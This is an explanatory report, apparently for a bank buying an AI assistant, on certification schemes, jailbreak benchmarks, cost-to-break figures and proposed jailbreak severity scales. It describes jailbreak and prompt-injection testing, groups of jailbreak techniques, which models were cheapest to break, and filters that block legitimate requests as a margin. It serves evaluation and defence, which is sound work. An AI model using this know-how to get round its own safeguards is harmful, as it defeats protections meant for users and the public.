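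OWASP's *Preface* to the draft allows anyone checking a requirement to use "testing, inspection, or audit". An assessor could therefore read the supplier's logs to confirm that the jailbreak suite ran, without running any attacks themselves. A buyer who sees a claim of "AISVS level 2" should ask who checked it and which of these methods they used.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, publishes AIUC-1 and updates it every quarter. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), another guide from a company that sells red teaming, reports that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. More than 100 security executives at large companies gave input on the standard, and firms such as Microsoft, Cisco, UiPath and ElevenLabs gave technical advice.

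AIUC sent the text of the 15 July 2026 release to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, along with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. These requirements matter most for jailbreaks and prompt injection:

| Requirement | Subject | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Adversarial inputs and prompt injection | At least quarterly |
| B002 | Detecting such inputs | Not mentioned |
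| B005 | Filtering inputs in real time | Not mentioned |
| C010 | Harmful outputs, such as offensive content and deception | At least every 3 months |
| C011 | Outputs outside the agent's purpose, such as political discussion | At least every 3 months |
| C012 | Other high-risk outputs that the supplier has identified | At least every 3 months |
| D004 | Unauthorised actions through tools | At least every 3 months |
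| F001 and F002 | Misuse for cyber attacks, or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm | Not mentioned |

B001 lists "jailbreaking attempts" among its examples of suitable tests. The examples come under a heading of "shoulds", but this doesn't make them optional the way "should" does in an ISO standard. AIUC designates evidence as mandatory or supplemental in a separate public registry, so a buyer has to read the registry as well as the standard. The standard changes every quarter, but B001's suggested list of attacks is still the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which NIST replaced in March 2025.

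The requirements on the most serious harms are the weakest. F001 and F002 require the supplier to "implement or document guardrails", so a supplier might satisfy them by describing the refusal training that another company gave the underlying model. Neither has a matching requirement for outside tests. Testers working under B001 might try a request for a phishing message, but B001 doesn't require it. The bank can get such tests through C012, which requires outsiders to test for phishing messages every three months if the supplier lists them in its own classification of risks.

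### Who attacks the agent, and what counts as passing

Two organisations share the work of certification:

1. An outside auditor that AIUC has accredited checks the supplier's policies and controls. Schellman was the first such auditor. The British standards body BSI also offers what BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* calls the "Operational Controls Audit".
2. AIUC attacks the agent as the supplier has deployed it.
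3. AIUC reviews the results of both and issues the certificate, which lasts 12 months if the agent keeps passing the quarterly tests.

The tester is therefore independent of the supplier but not of the body that issues the certificate. AIUC-1 has an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001 in that it tests the deployed agent. AIUC points out that assessing only the underlying model can't establish whether a company has configured its agent safely.

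According to Mindgard, the tests draw on more than 5,000 scenarios, including variants of jailbreaks and prompt injections, and AIUC expands the collection each quarter. The figure counts variations on attacks, not distinct techniques. Testers also attack the agent by hand, using chains of steps that scripts would miss. This manual testing could include adaptive attacks, depending on how long the testers have and whether they change their approach after a refusal.

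The test result required for the certificate is unclear. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman discuss the certificate in a podcast episode, *AIUC-1*, whose summary states that "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". Taken literally, this would exclude almost everyone. An agent with a 99.9% chance of withstanding each of 5,000 independent scenarios would have less than a 1% chance of withstanding them all. AIUC presumably tolerates some failures or lets suppliers fix them and try again. According to Mindgard, suppliers can do the latter, showing either that their controls held or that they fixed the weakness and had the agent retested.

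The value of a retest depends on which attacks the testers try. A supplier that blocks only the exact wording of a successful jailbreak will pass if the testers repeat that wording, but may fail if they rephrase it. Mindgard also found no published procedure for what happens when a certified agent fails a quarterly test. The bank should ask about this before making the certificate a condition of its contract.

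AIUC's filing includes a hypothetical case in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The test report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, any fixes and the remaining risk, and the financial institution then decides whether it can accept that risk. This division of labour is sensible if the institution sees the report as well as the certificate.

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to obtain the certificate, according to Mindgard. UiPath, an automation company, followed in March 2026, according to *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page promoting a testing tool. An anonymous wiki page, *AIUC-1*, also lists the Fin agent as a holder. ElevenLabs and UiPath helped to develop the standard.

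No holder of the AIUC-1 certificate appears to have published an attack success rate. According to the wiki, UiPath's announcement cites "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios", which is the number of tests and not their results. The podcast's summary mentions a 100-page audit report, which would be more informative and which a buyer could request.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's alternative

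The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for companies that develop or use AI. Suppliers can show how they meet the matrix through its STAR for AI programme. At level 1, a supplier answers a questionnaire about its own controls. At level 2, it also needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for which an outside auditor examines its management system.

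The matrix's guidance, Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, recommends assessment methods "including adversarial testing where applicable", by assessors independent of the teams that build and run the system. A separate team within the same company could meet that description, and "where applicable" lets the supplier decide that no adversarial testing is needed.

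The auditor's instructions are mainly about paperwork. For model assurance, Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* has the auditor confirm that policies exist, that senior managers have signed them, that staff have been trained and that the policies cover automated model updates. An auditor could complete these steps without sending the model a prompt. A STAR for AI entry may give the bank useful detail on how its supplier works, but of the two schemes, only AIUC-1 requires an outsider to attack the product.

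### When the tester also arranges the insurance

A company that holds an AIUC-1 certificate can buy insurance against losses that its AI agent causes, and ElevenLabs bought the first such policy. According to Mindgard, AIUC designs the cover, sets the price and earns a commission, while a licensed insurer such as Beazley issues the policy, pays the claims and carries the main risk.

AIUC therefore writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and earns money from the insurance. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity specialist whom Mindgard cites, compares this to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Security researcher Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at every stage, however AIUC structures its insurance business. Mike Kim, who runs an AI governance consultancy,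 objects that "the certifier and the insurer are the same entity". Beazley's role makes that slightly inaccurate, but Kim's advice that buyers should understand the arrangement before they commit is sound.

AIUC's founders reply that they have "skin in the game". AIUC's commission can shrink if the agents it certified cause expensive losses, so lenient tests could cost it money. A rating agency, by contrast, kept its fee when a bond failed. AIUC also has a better incentive than an ordinary certification body, since an ISO auditor loses nothing directly when a company it certified has a breach.

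The incentive is weaker than the phrase suggests, because AIUC stands to lose much less than the insurer does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier pays $100,000 for a policy, and AIUC earns a $15,000 commission plus a $5,000 bonus if losses stay low. If somebody hijacks the agent and causes a $2 million loss, the insurer pays the claim and AIUC loses its $5,000 bonus. The insurer, which has more at stake, could demand stricter tests or end the partnership, so the founders' argument depends heavily on how closely insurers such as Beazley examine AIUC's testing.

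Insurance also does little about harm that never leads to a claim. If a merchant hijacks the bank's assistant and steals from customers, somebody will try to recover the loss, but people who receive a phishing message may never learn which assistant wrote it. If few prompt injections appear in the public record, as OWASP found, insurers will also be slow to learn which tests predict losses. The insurance is optional, and when a certified company doesn't buy it, AIUC risks only its reputation.

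arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a reference site on software quality, cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative by one small company. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and concedes that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". If its scenarios omit a new kind of jailbreak, every agent it certifies could have the same undetected weakness. The bank can reduce that risk by hiring a second tester with no stake in the certificate or the insurance.

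## Measuring resistance: the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and FAR.AI's minimal standard

If the bank hires a second tester, someone has to decide what to measure. Neither AIUC-1 nor the published plans for ISO's red-teaming specifications set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

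Two organisations have published tests that a certifier could start from. MLCommons, the industry consortium, measures how much worse a model behaves under attack. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably.

### The MLCommons benchmark

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced version 0.5 of MLCommons' AILuminate jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. The test of a text model has four steps:

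1. The tester sends the model 1,200 hazardous requests in plain English, spread over twelve categories such as violent crime, privacy and hate.
2. A second language model, the grader, marks each answer as violating or not violating the benchmark's safety rules. The share of non-violating answers is the safety score.
3. A program rewrites each request with each jailbreak tactic in the set. The tester sends the rewritten requests, and the same grader marks the answers to produce a jailbreak score.
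4. The tester subtracts the jailbreak score from the safety score. MLCommons calls the difference the Resilience Gap.

Goel and colleagues ran the test on 39 open-weight text models. The average safety score fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack. The benchmark also converts scores into five grades, and 35 of the 39 models dropped at least one grade. In a smaller trial with images as well as text, the average score for five models fell from 83% to 58%.

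These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The models tested date from August 2025 or earlier. MLCommons withheld their names, as its policy requires for tests in development, so a buyer can't look up a supplier's model in the results. It chose the models for convenience, starting from a public top-100 list and skipping any that didn't run properly. The results don't include closed models such as Claude and GPT.

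The gap alone can also mislead, because if a model gives unsafe answers without any jailbreak, its score has little room to fall. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the twelve categories, at 6 points, but also the lowest score under attack, at 53%. If the bank's contract limited only the gap, a supplier could comply with a model that answers forbidden questions whether or not anybody attacks it, so the contract should also set a minimum score under attack.

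Another difficulty is that the jailbreak score averages all tactics equally. A model that always resists 19 of 20 tactics and always fails against the last would still score 95%. Goel and colleagues found that a few tactics caused much of the damage and that including weak ones diluted their effect on the score. They don't present version 0.5 as a measure of risk, partly because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

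### The link to ISO standards, and later versions

Goel and colleagues designed the benchmark to supply evidence for an ISO/IEC 42001 management system. A supplier would set a maximum gap for each category before release, repeat the test when the model changes or a new class of attack appears, and keep the logs for its auditor. This would add a pass mark, which the certificate lacks, but the supplier would still choose it.

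MLCommons takes its definition of a jailbreak from a planned update to ISO/IEC 22989, the standard on AI terminology. The draft wording that MLCommons quotes includes the statement that jailbreaks "cannot be completely prevented", so a certifier that adopted ISO's terms could hardly promise that a system is immune to them.

In February, MLCommons (2026) published a classification of single-message jailbreaks and a method for testing them, but stressed that this was not a benchmark release. Each attack belongs to exactly one category according to how it manipulates the model, so two laboratories can show an auditor that they covered the same kinds of attack. MLCommons' 2026 document on version 1.0 of the benchmark keeps the comparison between plain and adversarial requests. Goel and colleagues had planned to use hidden prompts for that version, which would make it harder for developers to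 train on the test.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard avoids the problem with averages by counting only universal jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines these as jailbreaks that succeed on at least 75% of the forbidden requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

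The researchers wrote 72 requests for each area. Half are technical questions that experts reviewed to make sure an honest user would have little reason to ask them. In the other half, the harmful purpose is more explicit. They then built 1,500 jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques. A program chose the combinations at random for 1,000 of these, and an experienced red-teamer chose them for the other 500.

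Trying every jailbreak on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers screened the jailbreaks in three rounds. They first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per area and kept those that succeeded on at least half. They tried the remaining jailbreaks on 24 new requests with the same pass mark, then tried those that passed on all 72. They applied the results separately to each model and area, so a jailbreak could be dropped for chemistry but kept for cyber attacks.

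They tested four companies' leading models through the companies' own programming interfaces in June and July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

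The first two costs are simple averages, the money spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that FAR.AI's random search cost roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. These are small budgets for a criminal group, but the attacker would also need FAR.AI's software, and the figures don't include the cost of developing it.

Timm and colleagues made a second estimate for an attacker who tries one combination after another, checks the promising ones more thoroughly and stops at the first success. This estimate accounts for jailbreaks that are nearly the same. In the areas where the random search had found something, the price rose to between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. Whether Gemini can be broken for under $300 therefore depends on the method of calculation, but Grok remained the cheapest to break under every set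 of assumptions they tried.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, overstates one result. It says the $58 attack on Grok extracted harmful information in every area, but the technical report requires success in only one area. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit, not an amount anyone spent. Timm and colleagues give the same figure wherever the random search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

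### What the Minimal Standard asks for

Timm and colleagues published the tests together with the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0. It lists attacks that a model should resist, and leaves the choice of defence to the developer. The 67 techniques fall into four groups:

| Group | Number | Role in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategies | 23 | Carry the forbidden request inside some other task or format |
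| Augmentations | 21 | Add material that makes the model more inclined to comply |
| Transformations | 17 | Change the form of the text, for example by encoding it |
| Follow-ups | 6 | Send a fixed further message after the model's first answer |

The standard covers these techniques both alone and in combination, which allows for more than 100 million different attacks. A developer meets the standard if its safeguards prevent every known or easily discovered attack of this kind from reliably producing usable help with the weapons and cyber attacks in the five areas. The leaderboard sets the threshold for "reliably" at 75%, so a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests about explosives wouldn't count as universal, though most people would consider it a serious failure.

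FAR.AI also recommends five measures for reaching the standard:

- monitoring the model's reasoning before the user sees an answer;
- monitoring signals inside the model that indicate harmful output;
- filtering inputs and outputs independently of the model;
- training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's;
- testing combinations of jailbreaks, not just single ones.

FAR.AI limited the standard to attacks that can be stopped by defences other leading developers have described publicly and already use in their products. A developer whose model fails therefore can't object that passing would require a scientific breakthrough. A failure is also more informative than a pass, because it reveals a weakness that better engineering could have prevented, while a model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks the standard doesn't cover.

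One objection is that the tested companies set the standard themselves, if indirectly. Timm and colleagues trace the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it isn't surprising that those companies' models passed. If every developer had weak defences, a standard built this way would be weak too. That matters less for a minimum standard. The launch post suggests that governments could require AI they buy to meet it. The bank could put the same requirement in its contract, but it would have to add fraud to the five areas, which cover little of what its customers are likely to try.

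FAR.AI's standard, unlike China's, sets no limit on refusing harmless requests. When FAR.AI sent its forbidden questions without a jailbreak, the interface for Claude Fable 5 blocked all of them before the model answered, but the test doesn't show how many harmless questions the interface would also have blocked. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, giving more weight to the first. Artificial Analysis tested open-weight models without safety filters and closed models through their developers' interfaces, so a difference between the two groups may come from the filters rather than the models.

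FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their defences. The published version includes no replies from them. Among the earlier models it covers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 did better than Grok 4.3 in biology, where the expert found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but it did about the same or worse in the other four areas.

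### What adaptive attackers find

FAR.AI set all of its jailbreaks in advance, and even the expert didn't revise the 500 chosen combinations after a refusal. Expert selection alone made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because searching for a weakness in each model separately would have been too expensive, but they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

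The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to jailbreak a model, and they can adapt their attacks as they go. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart in the effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. Computer Weekly reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

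Progress also varies between companies and subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of the institute's red team says that some developers' latest models might take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. He adds that companies have concentrated on a subset of misuse requests, so a model can look robust in its system card while people online easily get it to produce toxic text. A bank should not assume that if it takes hours to extract biological knowledge from a model, it will take as long to get a phishing message.

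The results for GPT-5.5 show how much the type of test matters. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations was universal against it, but the institute's experts had found a universal cyber jailbreak in six hours that spring. OpenAI's later fix may explain part of the difference, but the institute's attackers, unlike FAR.AI's, could also learn from each refusal.

Automation is making adaptive attacks easier to repeat. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It is one of the methods FAR.AI's standard excludes. A certifier that wanted to claim more than resistance to known attacks would have to include a similar method in its tests or pay skilled people to attack the system.

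However, hours of expert work are an awkward unit because a more skilled team needs fewer, and the same team gets faster as it gains tools and experience.

### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose the bank's tester tries 300 jailbreaks and the assistant resists them all. The true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, each attempt has a 0.99 probability of failing, so the chance that all 300 fail is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. A tester who wants 95% confidence therefore can't rule out rates below about 1%.

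After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tests. Timm and colleagues use the same rule for their $14,200 figure. They assume that about three universal jailbreaks could have been expected among the combinations they tried, and calculate the cost of finding one at that rate.

A rate of 1% doesn't protect the bank from a persistent customer. If attempts are independent, 100 of them succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI security, provides recent success rates per attempt. The table shows what some of these would mean for repeated, independent attempts:

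| Model and test | Success per attempt | At least one success in 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, public competition | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical weapons | 1.4% | 13% | 76% | Over 99% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological weapons | 2.9% | 25% | 95% | Over 99% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, public competition | 11.4% | 70% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Real attempts aren't independent. In the competition in the table, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in November 2026, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If everyone had sent the average of about 1,260 messages, each with an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone would have succeeded. Only about a quarter (1,179 people) did. Some people probably gave up after a few messages, and skilled ones could reuse whatever worked.

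The calculation therefore overstates the danger from someone who repeats the same failed idea, or whose account the supplier suspends after the tenth attempt, and understates the danger from someone who learns from each refusal. Once anyone publishes a working jailbreak, the next attacker may need only one try. A certifier should report the results for each attack as well as the overall rate, because a rate of 1% could mean that every attack works occasionally or that one attack in a hundred always works.

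### Errors in the grading

Automated graders can make errors as large as the differences they are supposed to measure. Goel and colleagues tested the MLCommons grader on answers to requests they had altered with jailbreak tactics. It passed 17% of the violating answers and wrongly flagged 30% of the acceptable ones. They consider this good enough for a draft, because the grader was consistent, but not for version 1.0.

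If the grader made mistakes at those rates on the 39 models, only about 19% of answers under attack would actually be violating, rather than the 40% it marked. The difference would be false alarms. But it marked 20% of answers to the plain requests as violating, which is less than false alarms alone should have produced. It must therefore have made fewer false alarms on those requests, so part of the Resilience Gap may come from the grader rather than the models.

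FAR.AI's graders err in the other direction. An answer counts as a successful attack only if three automated checks agree that it complies, stays on topic and contains enough of the harmful details. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the checks wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers and missed 24% of real jailbreaks. At those rates, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would be scored as working on about 69%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak.

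In biology, the checks missed a third of the real jailbreaks. A biological jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average, so it might not count as universal either. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because the checks confirmed ten biological jailbreaks against Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it seems. The zeros for Claude and GPT are better supported, because staff read 100 randomly chosen answers from each company's previous-generation model and found no jailbreaks that the checks had missed.

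### Moving models and secret prompts

The length of the conversation can also change a score. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared attacks that use one message with attacks spread over several. The success rates differed by as much as 55 percentage points for a single model, and which type of attack worked better depended on the model. MLCommons' text benchmark and its later classification both focus on single messages. FAR.AI allows one scripted follow-up, which is far from a real conversation.

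Models change faster than certificates do. By November 2026, Google and OpenAI had replaced the models in FAR.AI's July table, and Gray Swan was reporting attack success rates of about 6% for Gemini 4 Neon and between 1% and 3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on its tests for chemical and biological misuse. Those percentages can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, so they don't show how much either company has improved. A developer can also change the filters around a hosted model without changing the model's name, so a later tester may get a different result from what looks like the same product.

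Secrecy makes it even harder to repeat a test. MLCommons doesn't disclose its attacks or the papers they came from. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. FAR.AI publishes its method but gives the unredacted report only to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers who request it.

Testers have good reasons to keep their attacks secret, because published jailbreaks help attackers and make a test easier to game. But outsiders then have to trust the tester's choice of attacks, and Goel and colleagues found that the score depends critically on that choice. A certifier could reduce the problem by giving its prompts in confidence to a second laboratory, which would repeat part of the test on the same version of the system and publish any disagreement.

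## Rating how serious a jailbreak is: the Frontier Model Forum's 2026 proposal

A success rate measures how often a jailbreak works, but not how much harm it does. A jailbreak that gets the bank's assistant to swear at customers nine times in ten is less urgent than one that produces working malware one time in ten. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a system for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It is modeled on the way the software industry has rated ordinary flaws for about twenty years.

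### How the software industry rates ordinary flaws

Suppose a researcher finds that the bank's website lets anyone read other customers' statements. She reports this to the company that makes the software. If the company agrees that the flaw is real, it or another authorised body gives the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier that everyone can use to refer to it.

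The company or an outside analyst then scores the flaw from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. In version 3.1, the scorer answers eight questions. Four concern the attack: whether it works over the internet, how complex it is, what permissions the attacker needs, and whether a victim has to do anything. The fifth is whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component, and the last three are how badly the flaw harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into the score. A score of 9.0 or higher is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and below 4.0 is low.

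Standards and contracts use these ratings to set deadlines for fixing flaws. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, gives companies a month to install patches for critical flaws. FedRAMP's traditional rules for US government cloud services allow 30 days for high-risk flaws, 90 for moderate ones and 180 for low ones. An auditor can check compliance by comparing the date of the fix with the deadline.

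EchoLeak, a flaw that let a stranger extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, fitted this system well. Microsoft assigned it the number CVE-2025-32711 and scored it 9.3. The attacker needed no account, the victim didn't have to click on anything, and the possible loss of confidentiality was high. One company controlled the product and could fix the flaw.

The score still depended on judgement. Microsoft answered that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component. A rater who disagreed only on that question would get a score of 8.2, which is high but not critical.

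### Why jailbreaks don't fit

A rater could answer "none" to all three questions about harm for the phishing message from the bank's assistant, since the bank loses neither data nor service. The CVSS score would then be 0, whatever the other answers. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak that produced instructions for making a pathogen would also score 0. Raters could disagree, though, because some might count either output as a loss of integrity.

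CVE numbers are also designed for flaws that someone can locate in a product and eventually remove. A model's refusals come from training, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can block the wording of a jailbreak, but an attacker can reword it. It is then unclear whether the new version is a second flaw or the first one, still unfixed, which makes it hard to tell whether the developer has met a repair deadline. One jailbreak may also work on models from several companies, and each company would need its own fix.

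Exclusions in bug-bounty rules also keep many jailbreaks from reaching the people who assign numbers and scores. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only developers of leading models with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers before release and has contacts at others. Even with this access, he and his co-authors find that companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee action. Ordinary software companies can also dispute a score, but with CVSS both sides use the same questions to assess severity.

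One earlier attempt at a scoring system for jailbreaks is *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for generative AI. It is also based on CVSS. One of its three dimensions is the number of models and companies a jailbreak affects, so a technique that works on ten models scores higher than one that works on a single model.

### From an export ban to a rating system

The lack of an agreed scale became a political problem in June 2026, after Anthropic released two powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to PBS, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found how to bypass Fable 5's guardrails. The White House imposed export controls on Anthropic, which then had to suspend access to both models for all users.

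Officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was. On 18 June, Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework for assessing the severity of security flaws in new models, which would also guide possible government intervention. Its sources were two anonymous officials.

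According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was making Fable 5 available again and proposed an industry framework for scoring jailbreaks, explicitly modelled on CVSS. It followed this with an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, written with its partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity project. Anthropic acknowledges feedback from the government on the draft, but it is still a company's proposal, and there is no confirmation that the White House has adopted any version of it.

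In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). The AI Now Institute describes a voluntary review before release, whose details only the participating companies will see. These companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. It is not known whether the framework came out of the June talks or contains a severity scale. If it does contain a scale, the bank can't use it in a contract, because neither the bank nor its supplier can read it.

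The Frontier Model Forum's proposal followed on 10 November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system with three factors: the capabilities a jailbreak gives an attacker, its scope, and how easy it is to deploy.

### How the factors become a rating

The Forum's three factors closely match three of the four axes in the draft by Anthropic, a Forum member. The draft shows how such factors can produce a single rating, though the Forum may define or combine its factors differently.

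| Axis in Anthropic's draft | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | The attacker could get the same help elsewhere | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | It works on a single software vulnerability | It works on many |
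| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into a real attack? | The attacker needs great skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The rater works through the axes in order:

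1. The rater scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0, or "Informational".
2. Otherwise, the rater scores the other three axes and adds up all four scores.
3. The sum gives a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Levels 1 to 4 are low, medium, high and critical, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.
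4. The rater may raise the level but not lower it. Possible reasons include a single output that is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, the lack of any quick fix, and a combination with other unfixed jailbreaks that makes the risk much worse.

The first axis, capability gain, concerns expertise in hacking, while the third, ease of weaponization, concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak could help professional hackers but require so much careful prompting that few of them could use it. Unreliable output reduces the capability gain, because a novice who gets twenty supposed attacks from a jailbroken model can't tell which one works.

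What counts as a capability gain changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before then, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. The same finding from a model today would rate CJS-0 because, as SecurityBrief New Zealand explains, scanners and existing models can already find the flaw.

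The draft compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have, including comparable public ones. This makes sense as a measure of extra harm, but it means one company's weak safeguards can lower the ratings of another company's jailbreaks. FAR.AI's cost-to-break scores were under $300 for two leading models. If a rater counts a cheaply jailbroken model as an existing tool, a jailbreak that extracts the same help from a better-protected model adds no harm by this measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes a related point in its subtitle, calling frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model".

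### Scoring two invented jailbreaks

In the first case, a user finds an odd phrasing of one question that gets a model to explain a famous software flaw. The model should have refused, but the explanation is also in textbooks. In the second, a single prompt defeats a model's refusals across nearly every kind of cyber attack. The model then gives help as good as an expert's, which would have severe consequences if misused. Anyone can paste the prompt into a chat window, and somebody has posted it on a public forum.

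| Axis | Narrow trick, public information | Universal jailbreak, expert help |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, so scoring stops | Highest score |
| Breadth | Not scored | Highest score |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Highest score |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Highest score |
| Level | CJS-0, informational | CJS-4, critical |

The narrow trick stays at CJS-0 even if it works every time and thousands of people know about it. A benchmark that counted only forbidden answers would record the trick as a complete success for the attacker.

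The rating of the universal jailbreak depends partly on who finds it. If a trusted tester discovered it after months of work and told only the developer, it would score zero on discoverability. That would lower the sum, and might lower the level, until somebody published the prompt. A supplier would therefore have to rate a jailbreak again when it leaks. The draft is also unclear about how to score an easy jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret, because it could get zero for being secret or the full score for being easy.

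### What a standard could require

Anthropic presents its scale as a way for developers and governments to describe risks in consistent terms. A standard or contract could go further and attach duties to each level. With invented figures, the bank might require its supplier to:

- block a critical jailbreak within three days and tell the bank on the day it learns of it;
- block a high-severity jailbreak within 14 days and a medium one within 90;
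- delay any new release while a critical or high-severity jailbreak remains open.

Such a clause would be easier to audit than EN 304 223's duty to provide patches "where possible". A developer could also put the deadlines in its published framework, and California's Attorney General could then enforce them under SB 53.

The clause would have to define a repair as more than blocking the reported wording. It could require that the jailbreak still fail after a tester has spent a set number of hours rewording it.

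It should also limit how many legitimate requests the supplier blocks. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 distinguish four kinds of request: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk uses common to professionals and criminals, such as developing exploits; low-risk uses, such as scanning public systems; and harmless uses, such as fixing known flaws. The filters also block some requests of the last two kinds as a "safety margin", which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A supplier could meet a three-day deadline by widening this margin, but it would then block more customers' ordinary questions about fraud.

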